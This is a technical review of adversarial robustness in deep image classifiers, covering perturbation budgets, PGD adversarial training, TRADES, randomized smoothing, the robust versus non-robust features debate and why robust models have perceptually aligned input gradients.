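# Adversarial robustness and the interpretability, fairness and stability of deep classifiers

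## Robust classifiers, input gradients and what "interpretable" means here

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to stay correct when someone alters its input slightly to fool it. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that take the pixel values of a picture and return a label such as "dog" or "truck". After ordinary training, such a network can label new photographs very accurately but still fail on most of them once an attacker has made changes too faint for a person to notice. Several methods reduce this weakness. The classifiers they produce (robust models) also differ from ordinary ones (standard models) in ways the methods were not designed to produce. Researchers have studied whether people can understand what a robust model responds to, whether it treats similar people similarly, and how much its predictions depend on single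 training examples.

### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The limit is the perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$, and stating it requires a measure of size. If $\delta$ is the list of changes, with one entry for each pixel and colour channel, the two usual measures are

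$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2}.$$

Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than $\varepsilon$. An $\ell_2$ budget limits the overall length of the change, so the attacker can concentrate it or spread it out. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8. Budgets such as 8/255 arise because pixel values run from 0 to 1 and images usually store 256 levels. The norm, the budget and the attacker's knowledge make up the threat model. Researchers usually assume the worst case, in which the attacker has the network's weights.

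In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that such small changes matter because an image has so many coordinates that tiny changes to all of them can add up. CIFAR-10, for example, is a standard collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, and each photograph has 3,072 coordinates. Suppose a linear classifier whose weights all have magnitude 0.05 computes a score $w^\top x$ and returns "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Suppose also that a photograph of a cat scores +3.

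- With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, the attacker lowers each coordinate that has a positive weight and raises each one that has a negative weight. A single change moves the score by only 0.0016. But all 3,072 push the same way, and the score drops by 4.8, to −1.8. The cat is now a "dog".
- Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. They typically move the score by less than 0.1.
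- With an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, another common setting for this dataset, the best attack lowers the score by $0.5\,\|w\|_2$, or about 1.4. The cat survives.

Real classifiers fail in the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on digits attacked with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.25, though people can still read the attacked digits easily. Deep networks are nonlinear, but their designers build them largely from near-linear parts because those are easier to train.

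An attacker can also look for the smallest change that alters the label, with no fixed budget. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review of the field by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), defines both versions of the problem. The size of the smallest change is the input's distance from the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier switches from one label to another.

A norm only approximates whether two images look the same to a person. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed people CIFAR-10 images that an attack had altered within the usual 8/255 limit. From this small study they estimated that roughly 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label, so a classifier with a perfect score under this threat model would be mislabeling those images.

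### Training against the attacker

The most widely used defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images instead of clean ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

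Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its label, $\theta$ the network's weights and $L$ the loss, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. In the inner maximisation, the attacker finds the change within the budget that increases the loss most. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the changed images.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training relies on an approximation called projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attack starts from a random point within the budget and repeats one step:

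$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss. The attack moves each pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in that direction, and then the projection $\Pi$ pulls back any pixel that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value. Bartoldson and colleagues use ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255, which is enough to cross the full permitted range. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$ from the clean image. For an $\ell_2$ budget, each step follows the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole change if it is too long.

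To test whether PGD can stand in for the true maximum, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places, but with nearly the same loss and no outliers. The researchers conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that uses only gradients. The experiment is good evidence that PGD is strong enough, though it cannot rule out a rare and much worse perturbation that gradients don't lead to.

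Adding random noise to training images protects a network from adversarial examples much less than adversarial training does. When Goodfellow and colleagues added random changes of size $\varepsilon$ to each pixel of the training digits, the network misclassified 86% of adversarial examples, compared with about 18% after adversarial training.

TRADES is a variant that separates two goals which the min-max objective mixes together. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, observed that a classifier's error under attack is the sum of its error on clean inputs and a boundary error: the share of inputs that it labels correctly but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of the decision boundary. Their loss has a term for each:

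$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)+\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}(f(x),f(x'))\Big].$$

The first term rewards the right answer on the clean image. The second, which does not use the label, penalises the difference between the output on the clean image and the output on the nearby image where it changes most. The weight $1/\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. On CIFAR-10, raising this weight from 0.1 to 5 increased one network's accuracy under attack from 26.5% to 50.6% but reduced its accuracy on clean images from 91.3% to 81.7%.

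### Randomized smoothing

An adversarially trained network comes with no guarantee. All anyone can say is that the attacks tried so far have failed, and stronger attacks have broken many earlier defences. Randomized smoothing does give a guarantee, and gets it by changing how the classifier is used after training. Take any base classifier $f$, add Gaussian noise $\xi$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input many times over, and return the label that comes up most often:

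$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\,\Pr\big[f(x+\xi)=c\big],\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common label and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change with $\ell_2$ length below

$$R=\tfrac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the output of $g$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. They also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these two probabilities alone.

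The certified radius $R$ varies between inputs even though the noise level $\sigma$ is fixed. With two classes and $\sigma=0.5$, an image whose noisy copies get the same label 99% of the time has a radius of 1.16. If the noisy copies agree only 60% of the time, the radius is 0.13. So smoothing protects most where the base classifier is already steady under noise, and hardly at all near the decision boundary. In practice, the probabilities are estimated by sampling, so the certificate holds only with a chosen high probability.

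More noise allows larger radii but destroys detail in the image. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images as correct at radius 0.5, using a smoothed classifier with 67% clean accuracy. At radius 3.0 they certified 12%, and clean accuracy fell to 44%.

Smoothing is also useful apart from its guarantees, because it produces a robust classifier without the min-max objective. If a property appears after adversarial training but not after smoothing, robustness by itself is probably not the cause.

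### How robust the best classifiers are now

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the leaderboard's best entries correctly label 75.28% of CIFAR-10 images under attack at 8/255 and 62.12% of ImageNet images at 4/255, while the best standard models reach 99.5% and 91.0% on clean images. The CIFAR-10 figure under attack was 46% in 2017, against a somewhat different set of attacks. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, and the leaderboard may understate what is possible on ImageNet, since *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang et al., 2024) trained a very large network on web-scale data and beat the previous $\ell_\infty$ record there by 11.4 points.

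### Input gradients and saliency maps

The vector $\nabla_x L$ in the PGD step is an input gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each input coordinate. (Some researchers take the gradient of the score for one class instead.) An attacker uses this gradient to choose which pixels to alter, but someone trying to understand the network can also use it to see which pixels the output is sensitive to.

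A saliency map displays the input gradient as an image, marking the parts of the input that most influence the prediction. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) introduced these maps for individual images in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* and found them good enough to initialize a program that separates the object from its background. The maps are inherently limited because a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to the input. When a prediction is already highly confident, the gradient may be near zero even at the pixels responsible for that confidence.

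For a standard model, the input gradient plotted as an image tends to look like scattered noise. For the linear cat-and-dog classifier above, the gradient of the score is just $w$, and nothing in ordinary training pushes $w$ to look like a cat. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues remarked in passing that the weights of their adversarially trained network were more localised and easier to interpret. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues plotted the loss gradients of standard and robust models side by side. The robust models' gradients, of a kind now known as perceptually aligned gradients, matched what a person sees in the image far better. The researchers' explanation was that people ignore small pixel changes, so a network trained to ignore them too should end up with features closer to human ones.

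That is plausible, but adversarial training isn't the only way to get a readable map. Cohen and colleagues cite Smilkov and colleagues' finding that averaging a classifier's input gradients over noisy copies of an image also gives very readable maps.

### Three senses of "interpretable"

Papers on robust models often call them "more interpretable", and the word covers at least three different claims.

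The most common meaning of "interpretable" is that a person can make out the object, such as a dog, in the saliency map. This is mostly a claim about how the map looks.

In another sense, a network is interpretable if a single unit, or a single direction (a weighted combination of units), stands for one recognisable thing, such as wheels or fur. *Network Dissection* (Bau et al., 2017) made this measurable by comparing the image regions where each unit is active with regions that people had labelled. A network could have such units but noisy input gradients, or crisp gradients without such units.

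The most demanding sense concerns prediction. An explanation succeeds if a person who has it can tell what the model will do with a new input. It is easy to assume that a robust model passes this test, since its gradients look so familiar. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, give a reason for doubt, although they studied agreement between people and models and not explanations as such. With an image generator they made 1,008 pictures on which two adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched a given person's choice about half the time. That sounds damning, but the design partly forces it: two classifiers that always give opposite answers must average 50% between them. The better evidence comes from 17 other robust models that played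 no part in making the pictures. They matched people's choices 67.3% of the time, while people matched one another 81.3% of the time. A person who tried to predict these models by asking "what do I see?" would be wrong on about a third of the pictures. (These are hard cases by construction, and everyday photographs would surely go better.)

In 2020, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues described the readability of robust models as still to be confirmed, but noted that much research already relied on it.

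### The conjecture

If a robust model returns "dog" because of features a person would also pick out, such as the muzzle and ears, it might also be fairer than a standard model that relies partly on faint patterns an attacker can reverse. The robust model would be less likely to classify two people differently because of a difference nobody would think relevant. Its predictions might also depend less on single training examples, because muzzles and ears appear in thousands of photographs, while a faint pattern may come from only a few.

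The mathematics gives some support to the fairness half of this claim. The second TRADES term penalizes differences between a model's outputs on nearby inputs. Individual fairness requires that a model's outputs for two people differ by no more than the distance between those people, which is much the same condition, provided that someone can define the distance. The other half has less support. The min-max objective limits the damage an attacker can do by changing the input to a trained model, but it doesn't limit the effect of removing one photograph from the training set and retraining, which is what leave-one-out unfairness measures.

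## Robust and non-robust features

A robust model may rely on muzzles and ears, and a standard model partly on faint patterns. If this conjecture is right, robust training changes what a classifier learns. Tsipras and colleagues showed how this can happen in a classification problem simple enough to solve on paper.

### One strong coordinate and many weak ones

In their problem the label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has $d+1$ coordinates:

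$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1).$$

The first coordinate usually matches the label. Each of the others is noisy, with a mean shifted towards the label by a small amount $\eta$, so it barely helps predict the label on its own. Suppose $p=0.95$, $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$.

- The sign of the first coordinate gives the right label 95% of the time.
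- The sign of a single weak coordinate gives the right label 51.2% of the time.
- The average of all 10,000 weak coordinates has mean $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of only 0.01. Its sign is wrong only when the noise exceeds three standard deviations in the wrong direction, so it gives the right label 99.87% of the time.

A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore rely on the average of the weak coordinates. But an attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.06 can shift every weak coordinate by 0.06 against the label. The mean of the average then becomes $-0.03y$, and its accuracy drops to 0.13%. The same attack moves the first coordinate from 1 to 0.94 at worst, so its sign does not change and its accuracy stays at 95%.

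Using both kinds of coordinate doesn't avoid the problem. To prove this, let $e_1$ be a classifier's error rate on clean inputs whose first coordinate agrees with the label, and $e_2$ its error rate on clean inputs whose first coordinate disagrees. The classifier's overall clean error is $\delta=pe_1+(1-p)e_2$.

Now attack an input with label +1 whose first coordinate is also +1. Its weak coordinates come to look exactly like those of a −1, so nothing distinguishes it from a clean −1 with a misleading first coordinate. The classifier labels the attacked input correctly only when it would mislabel that clean lookalike, which happens at the rate $e_2$. By the same reasoning, it labels attacked inputs with a misleading first coordinate correctly at the rate $e_1$. Since $p\ge 1/2$, its accuracy under attack is

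$$pe_2+(1-p)e_1\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\big((1-p)e_2+pe_1\big)=\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

With $p=0.95$ the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. The bound allows 95% accuracy under attack only if clean accuracy drops to 95%, and a classifier that uses only the first coordinate achieves both.

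Adversarial training finds this last solution. On clean inputs, a positive weight $w$ on a weak coordinate adds $0.03w$ on average to the score for the right label. After the attack, it subtracts $0.03w$, so the min-max objective drives the weight to zero. More data would not help, because the limit comes from the data distribution itself.

Real images behave roughly similarly. When Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s, standard training put weight even on pixels that barely correlate with the label, while adversarial training put none on pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold set by the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with a budget of 8/255 raised a deep network's accuracy under attack from 0% to 41.9% but lowered its clean accuracy from 92.2% to 79.6%.

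The researchers also achieved robustness on the digits without adversarial training. They trained a linear classifier in the ordinary way, but only on the few pixels that correlate best with the label, and it withstood attacks better than the adversarially trained one. In that small task, at least, robustness depended on which features the classifier used, and adversarial training was only one way of selecting them.

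The trade-off between robustness and accuracy isn't universal. With few training examples, adversarial training can raise clean accuracy, as it did for digits. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives a two-dimensional example in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, yet standard training produces a fragile one. So the theorem explains how robustness can reduce accuracy, but it can't show that the accuracy lost on CIFAR-10 was unavoidable.

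### What counts as a robust feature

Ilyas and colleagues turned this picture into general definitions. A feature is any function $f$ that maps an input to a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. Let the labels be +1 and −1, and let $\Delta$ be the set of changes that the attacker may make.

- A feature is **useful** if it correlates with the label, that is, if $\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]\ge\rho$ for some $\rho>0$.
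- A useful feature is **robust** if it still correlates with the label after the worst change the attacker can make to each input: $\mathbb{E}\big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta}y\,f(x+\delta)\big]\ge\gamma$ for some $\gamma>0$.
- A useful feature is **non-robust** if the second condition fails for every $\gamma\ge0$. The attacker can then turn the correlation negative.

In the example above, the first coordinate has a correlation of 0.90 with the label, which falls to 0.84 under the attack. The scaled average of the weak coordinates has a correlation of 0.95, which the attack changes to −0.95. The average is therefore the more useful feature, but it is non-robust. With a budget of 0.01, its correlation under attack would still be 0.63, and it would count as robust. Calling a feature robust is therefore meaningful only for a stated norm and budget. The definition also doesn't depend on whether a person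 could recognise the feature.

### A training set with the non-robust features removed

Photographs have no predefined list of features, so Ilyas and colleagues treated the outputs of a trained network's penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores, as the features that the network uses. Their first experiment kept only the features of a robust network.

1. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5.
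2. For each training image, say of a dog, they picked another training image at random. They changed its pixels over 1,000 steps of gradient descent until the robust network's penultimate layer responded to it almost as it did to the dog.
3. They gave the result the label "dog" and added it to a new, "robustified" training set. Because they had picked the starting image without regard to the label, whatever remained of it should predict nothing.
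4. They trained a fresh network on the new set in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test photographs, clean and attacked.

As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network in the first step. The accuracies on the CIFAR-10 test set were:

| Training method and images | Clean | Attacked, $\ell_2$ budget 0.25 | Attacked, $\ell_2$ budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
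| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard training, robustified images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard training, control images | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The network trained on robustified images saw no adversarial examples during training, yet under attack at the smaller budget it classified nearly half the test images correctly, compared with 4.5% for a standard model. Changing the data was enough to produce some robustness, so the ordinary training procedure can't be the whole cause of the weakness. However, much of the robustness did not carry over to new images. Under attack at the smaller budget, a network trained on such a set scored 77% on its own training images, 62% on new robustified images and 48% on ordinary test photographs.

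Later tests were less favourable. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built their own robustified sets and used AutoAttack, which is stronger than PGD alone. Accuracy was 18.9% at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, not far from the original result, and 12.4% in one case with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. They concluded that adversarial vulnerability may not come from the data alone, and that training also needs to address weaknesses in the model. Their results varied greatly with the choice of data augmentation, such as random crops and flips, so any single figure for robustified data is hard to rely on.

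### Learning from images that look mislabelled

The second experiment tested whether non-robust features alone can support a classifier. Ilyas and colleagues ran PGD on every training image, with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, to make a standard network assign it to a different class, and then relabeled the image with that class. For example, a photograph of a dog, altered by an almost invisible pattern, would still look like a dog to anyone but now be labeled "frog". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with their true labels.

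With new labels chosen at random, the second network scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10 and 87.9% on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes such as "bird" and "fish". If the invisible patterns only exploited quirks of the first network, the second would have learned those quirks and scored about 10% on the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

Training on randomly relabelled images may still let a network learn from robust features, a problem that *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) examined. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) replied with an example in which a robust feature equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can shift it by 0.1. Random relabelling brings the feature's correlation with the label to zero, but the attack then shifts every image towards its new label and raises the correlation to 0.1. The new network could learn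 from this weak correlation with an ordinary, visible feature.

Ilyas and colleagues had also run a version that closes the loophole. They gave each image the label of the next class in the list rather than a random one, so all dogs became "frogs" and all cats became "deer". If there were only two classes and their labels were swapped, the cat-and-dog feature would have a correlation of −0.9 with the new label, and the attack could not reverse it. A network that relied on visible content would learn to call real dogs frogs. Yet the network trained on this data gave the true label for 43.7% of CIFAR-10 test photographs and 64.4% of Restricted ImageNet ones. On CIFAR-10 it gave the shifted label only 16.2% of the time.

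When the researchers made the perturbations with a robust network instead, the result reversed. The new network gave the true label 5.8% of the time and the shifted label 65.5% of the time. Small perturbations made against a robust model evidently carry few non-robust features, so the network learned what the pictures visibly showed.

The experiment also suggests why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the shifted-label set. Adversarial examples from the original network most often fooled the architectures that learned most from that set. If different networks pick up the same non-robust features from the same data, an attack on those features should work on all of them.

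### Are non-robust features real features?

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the paper. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer et al., 2019) reports that two of the commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but independently reproduced the mislabelled-image experiments. Goh found that leakage contributes a little to the random-label result, but found no sign of it in the shifted-label result. Since then, the debate has mostly been about what the results mean.

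*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial examples are unrelated to useful features. Nakkiran used a different method of attack to make adversarial examples that don't fool other networks, and a new network trained on them learned nothing about real photographs. Nakkiran also showed that adversarial examples can arise in data without non-robust features if the network overfits or some labels are wrong. In their reply, Engstrom, Ilyas and their co-authors agreed and said that they had never meant to rule out such "bugs". They claimed that a network without bugs would still be vulnerable because it would use fragile patterns that predict the label.

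*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) identifies a weakness in the definition of a useful non-robust feature. If a useless, fragile quantity is added to a useful robust feature, the sum can meet the definition, although its usefulness and its fragility come from different parts. But such "contaminated" features can't explain the shifted-label experiment, because an attack would reverse only the useless part and the useful part would keep pointing to the wrong label. In this respect, the experiment supports a stronger conclusion than the definitions can express.

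In a comment, Eric Wallace questioned how special the result is. He trained networks on another model's mistakes, and on its labels for images from an unrelated dataset, and these networks also did well on real test images. For example, they could learn to classify handwritten digits from pictures of clothing that a digit classifier had labelled. Engstrom, Ilyas and their co-authors replied that the same process explains these results, because the old model's labels transfer its features to the new model, which can do well only if those features predict real labels. That seems right as a defence of their conclusion, but it makes the result with the mislabelled dogs less mysterious, because the new network may have copied much of what it learned from the old one.

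Li and colleagues set a stricter test for a real feature, which is that it should be useful under several ways of learning. They used supervised networks to build robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10. They then trained new networks on each version with ordinary supervised training and with three self-supervised methods, which learn from unlabelled images by matching altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden patches or removing noise. They trained a linear classifier on top of each network and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieves on natural images. The lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for the robust version and 0.307 for the non-robust version, even though supervised training on the non-robust version worked well. They compare non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that someone plants in training images and that a classifier learns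 to associate with a label.

The test's design somewhat disadvantages non-robust features. A faint pattern that matters only because it predicts a label has little effect on a loss that doesn't use labels, so a self-supervised network may not learn it. But Li and colleagues also extracted non-robust features from self-supervised networks, and those transferred poorly too. Adversarial examples fooled supervised networks of different architectures but likewise seldom transferred between networks that learned in different ways.

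Much of this dispute is about what counts as a "real" feature. Ilyas and colleagues count a feature as real if it predicts the labels of new photographs, and the shifted-label experiment is strong evidence that non-robust features do. Li and colleagues want features that don't depend on the training task, and non-robust features mostly fail to meet that standard. Both results can be true because they rely on different definitions.

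Recent work has moved away from a single explanation of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) proposes a metric, based on an ensemble of networks, that helps to separate individual adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs" that don't. The title of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) names a different cause, the overlap of features inside a network's layers.

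### What robust networks represent

*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) visualizes the features a robust network has learned, which none of these earlier experiments examined directly. It compares standard ResNet-50 networks with ones adversarially trained under an $\ell_2$ budget, using the outputs $R(x)$ of the penultimate layer as each network's representation of an image $x$.

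Their first test was inversion, which takes a source image $x_1$ and a target image $x_2$ and searches for the change that brings their representations together:

$$\min_\delta\;\|R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\|_2.$$

With a standard network, the search almost immediately finds an image that looks nearly the same as the source, say a dog, but whose representation nearly matches that of the target, say a crab. With a robust network, the image comes to resemble the target. This worked from many starting images, and for targets from classes the network had never trained on.

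The researchers also measured how far the source has to move before its representation closely matches the target's. A small distance was enough for a standard network, but the robust network showed no close match until the permitted distance was much larger than the budget used in its adversarial training.

In the second test, the researchers chose one unit of the representation and changed an image to raise that unit's output as far as possible. In standard networks, this produced patterns that meant nothing to a viewer, and the result often still looked like the starting image. In robust networks, it produced recognisable features, and the same unit produced the same feature from different starting images, even from noise. The test photographs that activated the unit most strongly also showed that feature. By stopping the process early, the researchers could add features such as "stripes"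 or "red limbs" to a photograph and leave the rest intact.

Earlier researchers had obtained attractive pictures from standard networks by adding constraints that favour natural-looking images, which makes it hard to tell how much of each picture comes from the network. Engstrom and colleagues used no such constraint, so their pictures are better evidence about the network itself. But apart from the distance measurements, their evidence consists of pictures they judged by eye. They didn't ask viewers to name what each unit showed, nor did they count how many units had a nameable subject.

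All of their robust networks were also adversarially trained, so the pictures can't separate the effect of robustness from that of the training method. The Distill discussion offers a little evidence that helps separate them. Reiichiro Nakano found that style transfer, which repaints one image in the manner of another, works with a robust ResNet but not a standard one. It also works with two older networks, VGG and AlexNet, after ordinary training. Engstrom, Ilyas and their co-authors therefore measured how far an attacker can move each layer's output, relative to the usual distance between the outputs for two images. The early layers of VGG and AlexNet were almost as robust as those of the robust ResNet. Style transfer worked with these layers but failed with the later, less robust ones. The comparison covers only a few networks, but it suggests that robustness matters for style transfer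 even when it doesn't come from adversarial training.

### From robust to recognisable

Engstrom and colleagues explain the pictures much as Tsipras and colleagues explained readable gradients. They argue that a network trained to ignore changes that people ignore should end up with more human features. This is a sound reason to expect the network to drop certain features, but not to expect that the remaining features will be ones that people use.

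Suppose someone photographed all the cats in a dataset in a bright room and all the dogs in a dim one, so that average brightness is 0.6 for cats and 0.4 for dogs. An $\ell_\infty$ attack of 8/255 can shift a picture's brightness by only about 0.03. Brightness still separates the two groups under attack, so it is a robust feature by the definition, even though nobody would give it as the reason why a picture shows a cat.

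The theory in Ilyas and colleagues' paper points the same way. They analysed two classes with normally distributed inputs, means $\pm\mu$ and a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma_*$, which records how much the inputs vary in each direction. A standard classifier weights the input by $\Sigma_*^{-1}\mu$, so it relies heavily on directions in which the data vary little, and small changes along those directions can fool it. Robust training against an $\ell_2$ attacker replaces $\Sigma_*$ with

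$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma_*+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma_*+\tfrac14\Sigma_*^2},$$

where $1/\lambda$ grows with the budget and $I$ is the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. If $1/\lambda=0.1$, a direction with variance 1 ends up with variance 1.19, and one with variance 0.01 ends up with 0.137. The classifier's weight on the second direction falls by a factor of nearly 14, while its weight on the first falls by about a sixth. What robust training adds here is the attacker's measure of distance. The features become more human only so far as the $\ell_2$ norm resembles human judgement of what is a small change.

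So whether robust features are recognisable is a separate question, which only experiments can settle. Engstrom and colleagues' pictures suggest that many are. The finding that robust models agreed with people on only two-thirds of hard cases suggests that others aren't, or that the models combine them differently from how people do. People can also partly see what misleads standard networks. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed, well above chance, which labels a machine had given to most of the adversarial images they saw.

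Ilyas and colleagues argued that if a standard model relies on patterns that people can't make sense of, no explanation can be both readable and faithful to the model, and techniques that tidy up its visualisations will hide some of what it uses. Robust training eases this conflict by removing many such patterns. Even so, a visualisation that clearly shows a cat would not reveal whether the model also relies on the brightness of the room.

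## Why the input gradients of robust classifiers resemble the object

Tsipras and colleagues observed that the input gradients of an adversarially trained network resemble the object in the image, while those of a standard network look like noise. Similarly, changing a photograph of a dog step by step in the direction that raises the score for "cat" produces something like a cat if the network was adversarially trained. With a standard network, the picture still shows a dog but becomes grainy. Researchers call both effects perceptually aligned gradients. The adversarial training loss has no term for how gradients should look, so both effects need an explanation.

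### The same effect without adversarial training

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested whether randomized smoothing also produces such gradients. Their ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet photographs with added Gaussian noise, not on adversarial examples. They smoothed it with $\sigma=0.5$, chose a photograph and a target class, and took 300 gradient steps towards that class, averaging the gradient over 20 noisy copies of the image at each step. The steps could move the image up to an $\ell_2$ distance of 40, far beyond any usual perturbation budget.

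The results looked like the target class, as they do for an adversarially trained network, but they often lacked overall coherence (a picture of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes). At a noise level of $\sigma=0.25$, the process scattered features of the target class across the image, while at $\sigma=1$ it tended to produce a single object. Adversarially training the smoothed classifier as well, which makes it more robust, did not improve the pictures much.

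This is good evidence that adversarial training isn't necessary for the effect, although Kaur and colleagues judged all the pictures by eye. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of averaging gradients over noisy copies from that of training the network on noisy images. They also followed the gradient of the average of the network's raw class scores, because this gave better pictures than using the smoothed classifier's own probabilities. The pictures therefore come from a function closely related to the classifier that has the robustness guarantee, not from that classifier itself.

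### Distance from the decision boundary

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, offered a geometric explanation. They define a classifier's robustness at an image $x$ as $\rho(x)$, the $\ell_2$ distance from $x$ to the nearest decision boundary. For a linear classifier that returns the sign of $\langle x,z\rangle$, the input gradient is the weight vector $z$, and

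$$\rho(x)=\frac{|\langle x,z\rangle|}{\|z\|}=\|x\|\,|\cos\theta|,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the image and the gradient. Take an "image" with two pixels, $x=(3,4)$, whose length is 5. If the weights are $(0.6,0.8)$, they point the same way as the image, and the boundary is 5 away. With weights $(1,0)$ the distance is 3. With weights $(0.8,-0.6)$, at right angles to the image, it is 0. The only way to be more robust at this image is to have a gradient that looks more like it.

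For a general classifier with score function $\Psi$, Etmann and colleagues call the corresponding quantity the alignment:

$$\alpha(x)=\frac{|\langle x,\nabla\Psi(x)\rangle|}{\|\nabla\Psi(x)\|}.$$

The equality between robustness and alignment partly survives in deep networks. Most image networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. If such a network has no bias terms (the constants that each layer adds), doubling every pixel value doubles every score, and it follows that $\Psi(x)=\langle x,\nabla\Psi(x)\rangle$. Suppose also that the scores stay linear all the way to the boundary. Then the distance to the boundary equals the alignment, provided that $\Psi$ is the gap between the winning class's score and that of its nearest rival. Real networks do have bias terms, and for them the equality weakens to

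$$\tilde\rho(x)\le\alpha(x)+\frac{|\beta|}{\|\nabla\Psi(x)\|},$$

where $\tilde\rho$ is the distance under the linear approximation and $\beta$ is the part of the score gap that the bias terms contribute. When $\beta$ is large, a network can be robust without being aligned.

To test this, Etmann and colleagues trained 16 networks on handwritten digits and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at seven settings. They varied the models' robustness by adding the squared length of the loss gradient to the loss, with a different weight each time, rather than by adversarial training. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose steadily with the median robustness. On the digits, it rose and then levelled off.

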